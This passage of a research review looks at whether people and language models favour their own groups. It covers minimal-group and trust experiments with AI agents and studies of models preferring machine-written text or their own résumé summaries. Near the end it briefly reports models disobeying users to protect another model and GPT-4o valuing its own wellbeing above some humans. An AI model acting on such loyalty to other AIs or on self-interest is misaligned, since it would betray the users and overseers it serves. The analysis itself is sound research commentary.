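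This rule is close to a hyperbola with a large k. When kN is much greater than 1, the 1 in the formula hardly matters, and v is roughly V/k divided by N. But one kind of distance counts links between people, while the other counts positions on a list. Someone with ten friends, each of whom has ten friends, could fill a list of 100 almost entirely with people one or two links away. A steep fall in giving over two links may therefore correspond to a gentle fall over a hundred positions.

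The Harvard students did not follow the 1/d rule. In a second experiment, Leider and colleagues gave each student $45 and asked for the highest price they would pay for a partner to receive $30. A computer then drew a random price between $0 and $30. If the price was no higher than the student's limit, the student paid it and the partner got the $30. Students do best under these rules by answering honestly. A student who values the partner's gain at $12 but states $15 may have to pay $14, and one who states $9 may miss a chance to buy it for $10.

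The table compares the average limits, when decisions were private, with what the 1/d rule would predict from the figure for friends:

| Distance | Average limit | 1/d prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $12.77 | $12.77 |
| 2 | $8.97 | $6.39 |
| 3 | $7.14 | $4.26 |
| 4 | $7.68 | $3.19 |
| 5 | $7.09 | $2.55 |

The limits drop quickly at first and then level off at around $7. Students were still willing to pay about a quarter of what a schoolmate five links away would gain, though they had presumably never spoken to most such people. The limit for a nameless partner was $9.52. Both studies support the idea that friends get the most, but they differ on how little everyone else gets, which matters more for predicting how people treat outsiders.

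Social distance also reflects more than affection. Goeree and colleagues found that students tend to connect with others who resemble them, so a gift to a friend may partly be a gift to someone similar. Leider and colleagues found that generous students tend to have generous friends. In the second experiment, students who gave more to nameless partners also received more from their friends, because those friends were more generous in general, not as a reward.

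### Where the curve did not appear

Almost all of this evidence comes from a narrow set of people. Tiokhin and colleagues found 43 groups of participants in studies with methods comparable to Jones and Rachlin's, and 40 of the groups were from the United States, consisted of university students, or both.

To test the curve more widely, Tiokhin and colleagues ran a modified version with 40 American undergraduates, 200 people in rural Bangladesh and 44 in rural Indonesia. Many of the villagers could not read well, so an abstract "person 20" would have meant little to them. Participants instead named and ranked the 20 people outside their household to whom they felt closest. They then made six choices for each of the people ranked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. In each choice, they could give the person a gift worth between half a day's and a full day's wage (rice, in Bangladesh) or keep between 10% and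 100% of that amount for themselves.

For every choice, participants put the ticket they preferred into a lottery bucket behind a screen. The experimenters drew one ticket at the end and paid it out. Recipients did not learn who had given to them.

The analysis estimated how much a generosity score changed with the natural logarithm of the recipient's position, while holding constant how closely the two were related and which of them was needier:

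| Participants | Change per unit of log distance | Effect of a recipient being less needy than the giver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American students | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| Bangladeshi villagers | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| Indonesian villagers | −0.01 | −0.31 |

The last column compares these recipients with ones who were needier than the giver. The Americans' score started at 0.71 for an unrelated recipient who was needier than the giver, and it fell by roughly 0.30 between the first person and the twentieth, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Need mattered in all three places, but closeness made no detectable difference among the Bangladeshi and Indonesian villagers.

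In Indonesia, giving declined slightly with social distance in the raw data, but the decline disappeared once Tiokhin and colleagues accounted for need. In studies that don't measure need, giving to people because they are needy could therefore look like a preference for people who are socially close.

The Bangladeshi result is hard to interpret because 160 of the 200 participants gave nothing to anyone, so they could not give less to more distant people. The result held when Tiokhin and colleagues analyzed only those who gave something, but this left just 35 people. As a rough comparison, the Americans' score fell by about 14% of its starting value per unit of log distance (0.10 out of 0.71). The same percentage fall from the Bangladeshis' starting value of 0.15 would be about 0.02, but the data rule out a fall much larger than 0.01.

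The Indonesians were about as generous as the Americans at the start, so low giving cannot explain their result. But every Indonesian participant who gave anything switched back and forth between keeping and giving. They may have split the six choices between keeping and giving to make one overall contribution, even though only one choice would count. In the other two places, Tiokhin and colleagues found no sign that inconsistent participants discounted less than consistent ones, but they could not make this comparison in Indonesia because none of the givers there were consistent.

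Poor measurement of closeness seems an unlikely explanation. In all three places, participants reported feeling less close to people lower on their lists and were less closely related to them. What people said about their choices also matched what they did. Most people in each place mentioned need, but the Americans were the only group in which most mentioned the relationship. In Indonesia 45% mentioned it, almost always to say that one should help family, and in Bangladesh 15% did.

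Local norms may explain this. People in the Bangladeshi villages told the researchers that giving to someone who doesn't need it is frowned upon as a way of signaling superiority. In the Indonesian setting, people are expected to share windfalls, especially with the needy. Villagers may therefore follow a rule about who ought to receive help, whereas American students may go by their feelings. Tiokhin and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation, and say explicitly that they have not shown that humans in general are no more generous to those close to them.

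Other evidence suggests that poverty or rural life alone doesn't remove the effect. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* compared people in Hunan, China, people in St. Louis in the United States, and the Turkana of Kenya, who are mostly herders. Participants chose, for example, between $100 for themselves and $200 for a sibling, and the other person's closeness mattered in all three places. However, the recipients ranged from parents to strangers, a much wider range than a person's 20 closest friends and relatives outside the household. Both results could be right if people in many societies favor family over strangers, but people in only some of them favor closer friends over less close ones.

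*Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity* compared Chinese and French students in dictator games with real recipients. The Chinese students gave more to close family members than the French students did, but the groups did not differ significantly at any distance for people outside the family. The hyperbola was not the best fit for either group. The best model for the French students applied a fixed cut to the weight given to anyone other than oneself, then reduced that weight by a constant percentage with each further step in social distance. The Chinese data fitted a third kind of curve. Generosity fell with distance in both groups, but the formula for the decline seems to be much less general than the decline itself.

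The effect of distance also depends on which social ties researchers use to measure it. In field dictator games, D'Exelle compared several kinds of social network among the same people and found that distance affected generosity only when measured through friendships.

### Past the hundredth person

The hundredth person on someone's list is still an acquaintance, perhaps a former colleague or a friend's cousin. The task didn't measure giving to more distant people, and extending the formula to them gives implausible answers. With V = 75 and k = 0.05, people would give up only 15 cents for the person at position 10,000. Yet participants in Vyas and colleagues' dictator game gave more than a third of €10 to someone they knew nothing about. The tasks differ, but the gap is too large to rely on the curve for how people treat strangers.

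Generosity probably levels off instead, as it did at Harvard. The small effect of nationality across 42 countries supports this, since participants gave foreigners about 7% less than they gave compatriots, who were also strangers. Most of the decline seems to occur among people one knows.

The people at the top of the list are often relatives or members of the same household, and someone who gives money to a spouse may still share in it. Tiokhin and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding household members, and Leider and colleagues by studying students in dormitories. Jones and Rachlin's curve combines affection, kinship, shared finances and expected favors, so its k cannot be read as a measure of how quickly concern for others fades.

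A curve for money also may not apply to harm. *Social discounting of pain* applies the same kind of formula to an unpleasant outcome instead of a reward. Suppose Anna would dislike an electric shock as much as losing $10. If she discounts other people's outcomes with k = 0.05, the same shock to person 100 should trouble her only as much as losing $1.67, so she should prefer that person to suffer it. In experiments, however, people often accept pain to spare an anonymous person they will never meet again, and will even pay more to relieve another participant's pain than similar pain of their own. This fits Weisel and Böhm's finding that football fans who refused to help a rival club were much less willing to harm it.

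Participants in these tasks ranked only other people, so the curve does not measure how they value animals or machines. Anyone who wants to extend it to the distance between an AI and humans would first have to show that this distance belongs on the same scale.

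## Language models in minimal-group experiments

A language model is a program trained to continue text, most of it written by people. If people favor their own groups in what they write, a model may learn to do the same. Researchers have looked for this favoritism in the sentences models produce and in how models divide points between arbitrary groups.

### "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". Each model produced about two thousand sentences, which another program classified as positive, neutral or negative. Across the models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". For example, if 40% of a model's "They are" sentences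 were positive, 93% higher odds would mean that about 56% of its "We are" sentences were positive.

Human-written text has the same bias. The corresponding figures were 68% and 69% in four large collections of web text of the kind used to train models. Most of the models did not differ detectably from the human average.

Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) some models on Twitter posts by American Republicans or Democrats. Before fine-tuning, the odds of a sentence being positive were 86% higher if it began with "We are" than with "They are", and the odds of it being negative were 82% higher if it began with "They are". After fine-tuning, these figures rose to 361% and 550%. For a small model, GPT-2, they also tried removing sentences from the posts before training. Removing half of the positive "We are" sentences or half of the negative "They are" sentences made little difference,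 but removing all sentences of both kinds reduced the bias to about the original model's level or below it. Training models to follow instructions, as companies do with chatbots, reduced negativity after "They are" but did not detectably reduce positivity after "We are".

This is good evidence that models learn the slant from their training text, but much weaker evidence that a model has a group of its own. After training on Republican posts, GPT-2 completed one sentence with "the evil Democrats who have failed America", and the "we" in such text is the Republican party. The model continues the text as its usual writers would, so the group that "we" refers to changes with the writer. The pronouns are also an imprecise measure of group membership, because "We are" often begins a company's description of itself and "They are" can refer to objects such as shoes.

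Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (*Localized, unstable, and entangled*, 2026) looked for the source of the slant inside four models, the newest being Llama-3 8B. They found a small set of internal connections that contributed most to it. Interfering with those connections reduced the slant more than interfering with the same number of random ones, but also made the models substantially worse at judging grammar, completing everyday scenarios and predicting ordinary text. These models therefore seem to have no separate component for "us and them" that engineers could remove.

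### Tajfel's matrices, with 64 copies of one model

The human experiments measure favoritism through decisions about who gets what, so Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a task like the one Tajfel gave his schoolboys. They created 64 agents, each a copy of the model with its own description and a memory of earlier rounds, and split them at random into two groups.

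In each round, an agent chose one of 13 columns to divide points between two others. Column 7 treated both recipients alike. When the recipients came from different groups, lower columns gave more to the ingroup member and less to the outgroup member. The three types of matrix differed in how much the outgroup member lost for each point the ingroup member gained:

| Matrix (ingroup / outgroup) | Column 1 | Column 4 | Column 7 | Column 13 |
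| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double penalty | 12 / −21 | 6 / −9 | 0 / 0 | −21 / 12 |
| Equal penalty | 18 / 6 | 15 / 9 | 12 / 12 | 7 / 18 |
| Half penalty | 19 / −14 | 7 / −8 | −2 / −2 | −14 / 19 |

In a second version, all 64 agents formed one group, and Wang and colleagues told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans. The average columns chosen were:

| Matrix | Both from own group | Both from other group | One from each group | One from each, other group human |
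| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double penalty | 6.78 | 6.72 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal penalty | 6.84 | 6.88 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half penalty | 6.78 | 6.47 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents were close to even-handed when both recipients came from the same group, and favored their own group when the recipients came from different groups. The equal-penalty matrix gives the clearest result, because the two recipients' points add up to 24 in every column except the last, where they add up to 25. An average of 4.17 on this matrix means that the ingroup member got roughly 15 points and the outgroup member 9.

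The half-penalty result is harder to interpret. Columns 1 and 13 each give the two recipients 5 points in total (19 − 14), while column 7 gives them −4. An agent that wanted only the largest total would therefore avoid the middle without favoring either group, but one that also slightly preferred its own group would have a second reason to go all the way to column 1. A preference for larger totals may have added to the bias in this matrix, but it cannot explain the bias in the other two.

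The choices also don't require hostility. In the double-penalty matrix, column 5 gives the ingroup member 4 points and takes 5 from the outgroup member, while column 7 gives both zero. Under the formula from Böhm and colleagues, column 5 is better whenever the weight on outsiders' points is less than 0.8 times the weight on fellow members' points, so someone with considerable goodwill toward outsiders could choose it. The matrices also cannot show whether the agents wanted more points for their group or a larger lead over the other one, since every step toward column 1 increases both. Tajfel's matrices included choices where these two aims conflict.

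The 64 agents were all one model, GPT-4o-mini, given 64 descriptions, so the experiment was effectively smaller than one with 64 schoolboys who had different upbringings. The statistical tests show that GPT-4o-mini behaves this way fairly reliably with these instructions, but they cannot show that language models in general do.

### Do the agents favor AIs over humans?

In Wang and colleagues' study, ingroup bias appeared when both groups consisted of AI agents and disappeared when the other group was human. This comparison doesn't support the paper's title, which suggests that agents regard each other as "us" and humans as "them".

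It is also doubtful that the agents treated AIs as their ingroup. Wang and colleagues told every agent that it was a pupil at a boarding school, with an age, a name and interests. Neither this description nor the instructions for dividing points mentioned AI. One agent, Student 32, chose column 7 for two members of the same group and explained that this was fair. When the recipients came from different groups, it chose column 1 to reward "my classmate in Group A". The ingroup in these explanations is a pupil's classmates.

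Wang and colleagues propose that the bias disappeared because models learn a norm of treating humans fairly, which overrides a tendency to favor their own group. That is plausible, since companies train models to be considerate toward people. But the change also replaced a rival group of pupils with a group described differently. A model playing a schoolchild might also drop the rivalry if the others were teachers or children from another school. Without such a comparison, the result cannot show that the word "human" had a special effect.

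The bias returned when Wang and colleagues made the agents doubt that the others were human. This result is consistent with both a norm that depends on believing the other party is human and the simpler explanation, because an agent with such doubts is partly back in the conditions of the original experiment. To test for a preference for AIs, researchers would have to tell the agents that they are AIs and have them divide points between another AI and a human. A model's preference for AI-written text would be a different kind of evidence.

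Two older objections to Tajfel's study also apply here. Yamagishi thought the boys favored their own group because their outcomes depended on how others allocated points, and the instructions told each agent that its own outcome depended on others in this way. Gerard and Hoyt suspected that the boys guessed what was expected of them. GPT-4o-mini may well have learned the usual result from its training text, since textbooks describe Tajfel's study at length and a prompt with pupils, two arbitrary groups and a matrix of points closely resembles it.

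### Small differences over 500 turns

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, studied repeated interactions between agents, using six small models from different developers. In each run, 20 agents took a total of 500 turns. Half the agents belonged to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon, names chosen because they mean nothing.

On each turn, the simulation paired one agent with another at random, and the first agent chose whether to compliment its partner, cooperate, propose an alliance, respond neutrally, criticize, or gossip about someone else. Each agent had a trust score for every other agent, which ranged from 0 to 1, started at 0.5, and changed by fixed amounts. A compliment added 0.15, cooperation added 0.20, a neutral response changed nothing, and criticism subtracted 0.15.

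Lee measured bias as average trust in fellow members minus average trust in outsiders:

| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Labels visible, with scarcity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 2 | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

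When labels were hidden, agents did not know which group their partner belonged to, so they could not have favored their own group. This is a simpler explanation for the difference between the first two columns than Lee's, which likens it to the finding that people discriminate only when a group is on their minds. The first column is a worthwhile check that the simulation has no built-in bias, but it is not evidence about the models' psychology.

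When labels were visible, the agents favored their own group mostly by being friendlier to it, and they hardly ever criticized anyone. In one run, a Qwen3 agent from Kappa met two agents it trusted equally. It greeted the one from Tilon neutrally and complimented the one from Kappa. Like the German football fans, the agents were more willing to withhold kindness than to do harm. Someone who counted compliments and criticisms without checking who received them could therefore miss the bias.

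The rules of the simulation turn small differences in behavior into lasting differences in trust. Suppose agents compliment fellow members in 90% of meetings and outsiders in 80%, and otherwise respond neutrally. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so in 500 turns each pair meets about 2.6 times. Trust then rises by

Fellow members: 2.6 × 0.90 × 0.15 ≈ 0.35

Outsiders: 2.6 × 0.80 × 0.15 ≈ 0.31

The gap is about 0.04. Half of it exists only because a compliment raises trust in both directions, so the recipient automatically trusts the giver more, whatever the recipient would have chosen to do. Every prompt also includes the trust scores, so an agent that already trusts its own group more may treat that group even better.

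Lee estimates that each percentage point of difference in behavior adds about 0.012 to the gap, or 0.12 in this example. That looks too high, because when Llama agents complimented fellow members 11.9 percentage points more often than outsiders, the gap was 0.033, not the 0.14 that Lee's estimate predicts. The simple calculation gives a figure close to 0.033 after allowing for trust scores that reach their maximum.

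The maximum also casts doubt on Lee's expectation that longer runs would produce wider gaps. The gaps were still growing after 500 turns, but an agent needs only four compliments to go from 0.5 to full trust, and almost nothing in these runs lowered trust. In a long enough run, nearly all agents should come to trust each other completely, and the gap should close. The gap might persist if trust faded or agents competed for a limited number of partners.

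To create scarcity, Lee let each agent cooperate or propose an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. Realistic conflict theory predicts more bias when resources are scarce, but the gap shrank in all six models. This is a poor test of the theory because the two groups were not competing for anything. The limit also gave agents fewer ways to favor anyone. OLMo agents had cooperated on 68% of turns without the limit, and the program replaced most of that cooperation with neutral responses once the limit applied.

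Lee reports effect sizes between 0.84 and 4.52, which would be very large in a human experiment. Each is the gap divided by the variation between repeated runs of the same model, and those runs varied little. The effect sizes therefore show that the gap is reliable, not that it is large, and Lee warns against comparing them with the usual benchmarks.

The agents may have taken the labels as a hint. Lee tried to rule this out with different instructions, which told agents that group cohesion could be an advantage and that the groups were rivals. Lee reasons that if the models were following hints, a stronger hint should produce more bias. Effect sizes were smaller in four of the six models. But three of those four now complimented almost everybody, on 98% to 99% of turns, which left little room to treat the groups differently. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models were following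 hints.

### Newer models, and a reason not to give

Lee tested no leading models and notes that their more intensive training might change the result. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen (2026) ran similar experiments on fifteen OpenAI models and three Anthropic Claude models, including several released in 2026. The agents belonged to arbitrary groups such as Blue and Gold and divided ten points between a fellow member and an outsider. Chen ran one version in which the agents could not keep any points for themselves, as in Tajfel's experiments with boys, and another in which they could.

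Chen measured the effect of a bare label by comparing agents who saw the recipients' groups with agents who did not, before the agents had any history with each other. A value of 10 would mean that the label alone moved all ten points to the fellow member:

| Model | Label effect, no points to keep | Label effect, points to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.72 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 |
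| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.68 | 2.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Most of the OpenAI models therefore reproduce the minimal-group effect, some far more strongly than people do. GPT-4o-mini, which Wang and colleagues used, shows one of the weaker effects. The newest models in the table, GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models, split the points evenly. Their developers may have trained them to be fair, or the models may recognize a famous test of bias. An even split in this task is weak evidence about how they would treat groups in a situation that looks less like an experiment. Also, none of Chen's groups consisted of humans.

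Chen concludes that the large label effect comes mostly from the version in which giving costs nothing. Wording matters in that version. When Chen deleted the statement that the agent would receive nothing either way, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half to a quarter. Saying "team" instead of "group" raised the label effect to its maximum in two models. Billig and Tajfel had noticed something similar in people when they added the word "group" to their instructions.

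When agents can keep points, the label effect shrinks partly because they have fewer points left to divide unequally. In one test, agents with this option kept about four points, and the label effect fell to about 2.6. That was still 43% of the six points they gave away, compared with a typical 60% when they had to give away all ten. Giving up points was also only a nominal sacrifice, since a model has no use for them, whereas Chen and Li's participants could exchange their tokens for money.

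### Copying the group or repaying individuals

Most of Chen's agents favored their group more after ten rounds of dividing points with the same seven others, at least when they could keep points for themselves. GPT-5.6 Terra's favoritism rose from about 2 points to 10. Part of the increase arose because agents kept fewer points and so had more to give. Agents that hadn't played the ten rounds kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average, depending on the model, while most agents that had played them kept fewer than 3. An agent that always gave only to fellow members would show much more favoritism once it stopped keeping points.

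To find out what the agents took from their history, Chen wrote false ones. In some, each group had favored its own members. In others, everyone had split evenly, or the agent's own group had favored the other group. In a fourth kind, the groups favored their own members in general, but the fellow member now waiting for points had been stingy to the agent and the outsider had been generous. The agents then divided points between two others whose group labels were hidden but whose code names they knew. The table shows how many more points the fellow member got:

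| Model | Groups favored their own | Everyone split evenly | Own group favored the other | Stingy fellow member, generous outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.73 | 0.93 | −5.61 | 2.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.62 | 0.22 | −8.02 | −7.71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

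GPT-6 Astra's even splits were thus not a fixed habit. When its agents created their own history, they began by splitting evenly, saw everyone else do the same, and continued. When they were given a history of favoritism, they favored their own group too. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly did not favor its own group, though it would favor the other group. The third column of figures also makes it unlikely that the models were just repeating Tajfel's result.

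Chen interprets this as conformity, in which agents do what they have seen their group do unless they know something about the individual. But simple repayment also explains much of the table. Fellow members had been generous to the agent when its group favored its own members, and stingy to it when its group favored the other group. An agent that ignored groups and gave most to whoever had given it the most would behave much like GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving the recipients new code names while keeping their labels hidden removed the favoritism almost completely in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, as one would expect under either explanation.

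In 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, a history of favoritism also made agents favor a newcomer with their own group's label over one with the other label. Repayment cannot explain this, because neither newcomer had given them anything. Conformity and Yamagishi's theory both predict it, the latter because the agents' own group had treated them well and they could expect the same from its new member.

Another of Chen's experiments gives conformity somewhat better support. Two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the others went along. GPT-5.6 Terra agents then favored other members of their group by only 2.3 points, even after a long peaceful period. The figure rose to 6.1 if the offenders apologized, 6.9 if they returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. The reprimand gave the agent no points to repay, but it showed that the group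 disapproved of mistreating its members. It may also have given the agent reason to expect better treatment. To separate the two explanations, Chen would need a history in which fellow members favor each other but have never dealt with the agent.

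## Would an AI trained on human behavior treat humans as an outgroup?

Neither Chen's experiments nor those of Wang and colleagues show whether a model would favor AIs or humans when it acts as an AI. That depends on what it has learned from human favoritism. It may have learned a general rule to favor its own kind, in which case it would favor other AIs and treat humans as the outgroup. Or it may have learned an attachment to humans, because humans wrote its training text and mostly care about one another.

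### A rule or an attachment

Suppose a girl grows up in France among people who support the French football team. She may have learned to support France, or to support the team of whatever country she belongs to. Nobody can tell which from her behavior unless she changes nationality, for example by becoming Brazilian.

Text written by people has the same ambiguity. The writer is nearly always human, so "my kind" and "humans" refer to the same group, and both lessons fit the text equally well. They lead to different behavior only when the writer is not human, such as when a model answers as an AI assistant.

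Hu and colleagues' sentence-completion results favor the rule, since the group that "we" referred to changed with the writer. In a later version of the study, with 77 models, they found both favoritism and hostility in nearly all base models (those not further trained as assistants) but in only some of the models trained as assistants. But a model that applies the rule on a human writer's behalf may not apply it to AIs.

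In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found something similar inside two models. They identified a pattern of internal activity that predicted which of two tasks a model would choose. Harmful tasks normally scored lower than harmless ones on this measure, but the order flipped when the model played an evil character. A model's displayed preferences may therefore belong to the character it is playing. If so, even a model that had learned the rule would favor AIs only when playing an AI that thinks of AIs as its own kind. Much fiction about robots has such characters, but companies train their assistants to play a helpful character.

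The economist Robin Hanson regards future AIs as descendants of humanity that will inherit much of our culture, and he sees much of the fear of them as partiality toward our own kind. But if AIs inherit human psychology, they may also inherit this partiality and favor their own kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discusses Hanson's view in a series of essays on "otherness", argues that one can worry about an AI without objecting to its being different. He thinks the important questions are what the AI values and how it would treat those who differ from it.

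Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a third possibility, that an AI could be very capable and not care about anyone. He argues that both kindness and rivalry in people depend on innate social drives, which an AI that learned from rewards might lack. In the formula from Böhm and colleagues, people typically give an outgroup a small positive weight γ, while this kind of AI would give everyone a weight of zero, so humans would be better off if it treated them as an ordinary outgroup. Byrnes distinguishes this kind of AI from language models, which can pick up human behavior directly by imitating text.

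### A taste for machine-written text

Some of the best-known evidence that models favor AIs comes from choices between texts. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave language models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one by a human and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Thirteen people, six for each kind of item, judged similar pairs without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each chose the item with the machine-written description:

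| Item | Written by GPT-4: models | Written by GPT-4: people | Written by GPT-3.5: models | Written by GPT-3.5: people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

If the models preferred GPT-4's descriptions only because they were better, the human judges should have preferred them as often. For products, the human judges clearly preferred them less often, though six judges make an imprecise baseline. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

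The true preference for machine-written text may have been stronger than the table shows, because some models tended to pick whichever text came first. Suppose a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine-written text in 90% of the remaining cases. If each kind of text comes first equally often, the model will choose machine-written text only 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9).

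Laurito and colleagues describe the result as a possible "antihuman" bias. But nobody told the models who had written the descriptions, so the models may have favored a writing style rather than a group. Someone who prefers short sentences will favor writers who use them, without necessarily caring about those writers. Billig and Tajfel had to separate similarity from group membership for the same reason.

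Researchers could distinguish a preference for machine-written style from favoritism toward AIs by swapping the labels, presenting the machine's text as human-written and the human's text as machine-written. A model that favors the style would still choose the machine's text, while one that favors AIs would switch to the text labeled as an AI's.

These explanations predict different things, though a person whose product loses may not care which is right. If the model just prefers a style of writing, a seller can get around that by having a model write the description, although Laurito and colleagues point out that this amounts to a tax on people who want fair treatment. A preference for a style also gives a model no reason to favor AIs when it divides money or decides whom to protect.

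Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested a more consequential choice. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used, and had models write new versions of the summary at the top. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human's. After adjusting for length, tone and other measurable features, the researchers found that the larger models preferred their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. A difference of 82 points means that the model chose its own summary about 91 times out of 100 and the human's 9 times.

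Loyalty to itself cannot explain all of a model's choices. GPT-4o chose summaries by another company's model, DeepSeek-V3, over its own about 70% of the time. This would make sense if both models prefer the same style and DeepSeek-V3 writes it better. It is also consistent with loyalty to AIs in general, but again, the summaries had no labels identifying their source.

Xu and colleagues think models partly recognize their own writing. They told models to ignore whether a human or an AI had written a summary and to focus on the quality of the content. The preference fell from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o, from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. This shows that instructions can reduce the bias, but not that recognition causes it, because telling a model to focus on content should also weaken a preference based on style.

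### Telling models who is an AI

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, did use labels. They gave 12 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) questions with one correct answer. Before answering, each model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. In one version, they told the model that it was an AI assistant and that the others were either AI assistants "like you" or humans. In other versions, they named the participants' model families or arbitrarily divided the participants into a Blue and a Green group.

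Without any labels, the models gave up their own answer for the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. With labels, they did so in the following percentages of trials:

| Groups | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from other group | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIs and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 points |
| Own model family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 points |
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 points |

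The models followed AIs significantly more than unlabeled participants, but they did not follow humans significantly less. The gap between how much they followed AIs and humans was less than half the gap between two meaningless colors. If the models treated humans as an outgroup, they did so more weakly than with any other outgroup in the experiment.

Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may protect humans from the usual penalty. They also note that models may have assumed the unlabeled participants were human, which would make the baseline nearly the same as the human condition. The experiment is therefore better at measuring the gap between AIs and humans than at showing whether that gap is a bonus or a penalty.

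Even the gap between the AI assistant and the random person may not reflect favoritism, because many of the questions tested scientific knowledge and a model may expect an AI assistant to know more science. Everett and colleagues would call this expectation a belief rather than a preference. No such expectation can explain the gap between Blue and Green. The models also had nothing to divide between the participants, so the experiment measures whose answers they follow but doesn't test whose interests they favor.

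Following a wrong majority can still do damage, and a lone dissenter did not reliably help. When one outsider gave the correct answer against a majority from the model's own group, the model followed the majority more often, in 21.4% of trials on average instead of 16.7%. The increase was smallest when the outsider was a human among AIs. Having models reason step by step before answering cut agreement with an unlabeled wrong majority to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects, though a small difference between Blue and Green remained.

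A stronger form of loyalty would be models helping each other in ways that leave someone worse off. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes tests in which leading models disobeyed users to protect another model.

### Whose welfare counts

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied directly how models weigh human and AI interests. They had models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes and fitted a curve to the choices. The value of N units of some good X, such as years of healthy life for a particular person, was

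U = a·ln(N) + b

where a measures how much the number of units matters and b how much the model values X apart from the number. Two curves together give an exchange rate, the number of units of one good that is worth as much as one unit of another.

By this measure, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The first result suggests selfishness rather than ingroup favoritism, since a selfish agent puts itself ahead of its own group too. The second is closer to ingroup favoritism, but it concerns only some humans. A model that favors humans overall could still value other AIs above the humans it values least.

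Mazeika and colleagues also scored outcomes by how much each would spread AIs similar to the model. The models' preferences correlated moderately with these scores, with some correlations above 50%. This result, which Mazeika and colleagues call preliminary, may be the closest in the study to a preference for one's kin.

Exchange rates from such curves are easy to misread. If a is the same for both goods, the rate is

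e^(difference in b / a)

If the values of b differ by 0.5, one unit of the preferred good is worth about 1.6 units of the other when a = 1, and about 12 when a = 0.2. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between two groups, or from a weak preference in a model whose choices depend little on quantity.

The models also had to pick one of the two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with an added option to stay neutral, and GPT-4o consistently valued the lives equally. This is a serious objection to the results on nationality. It probably also weakens the results on AIs and humans, which the repeat did not test.

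*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) used a different method and got a result that looks much better for humans. Models chose between two tasks and then carried out the one they chose. OLMo 3.1, an open model, preferred tasks that helped the user over tasks that benefited the model itself. The difference was at least 3 points on a scale where helping the user scored 6.4 and refusing both tasks scored zero. Either a general attachment to humans or training to serve whoever is asking would produce this preference.

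The same ambiguity affects a larger study of what models choose to do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 leading models preferred questions in which the user seemed distressed. That preference might reflect concern for people, but it might also come from training, because companies reward models for responding well to people in distress.

### What models read about their users

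If a model has learned an attachment to humans from text, different text might weaken it. Kumar and colleagues tested this by further training copies of Qwen3-32B on about 12,000 invented documents each. The documents described people using AI assistants for the same tasks, such as reviewing scientific literature. Most users in the prosocial set wanted to help others, while most in the antisocial set wanted to exploit them, for instance by leaving out evidence to mislead their research funders.

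The models then played the trust game as the investor, with $10 to send. In some versions, Kumar and colleagues first showed them ten earlier exchanges in which the partner had returned either a lot or very little. In others, a random device with the same record decided how much came back. The average amounts sent were:

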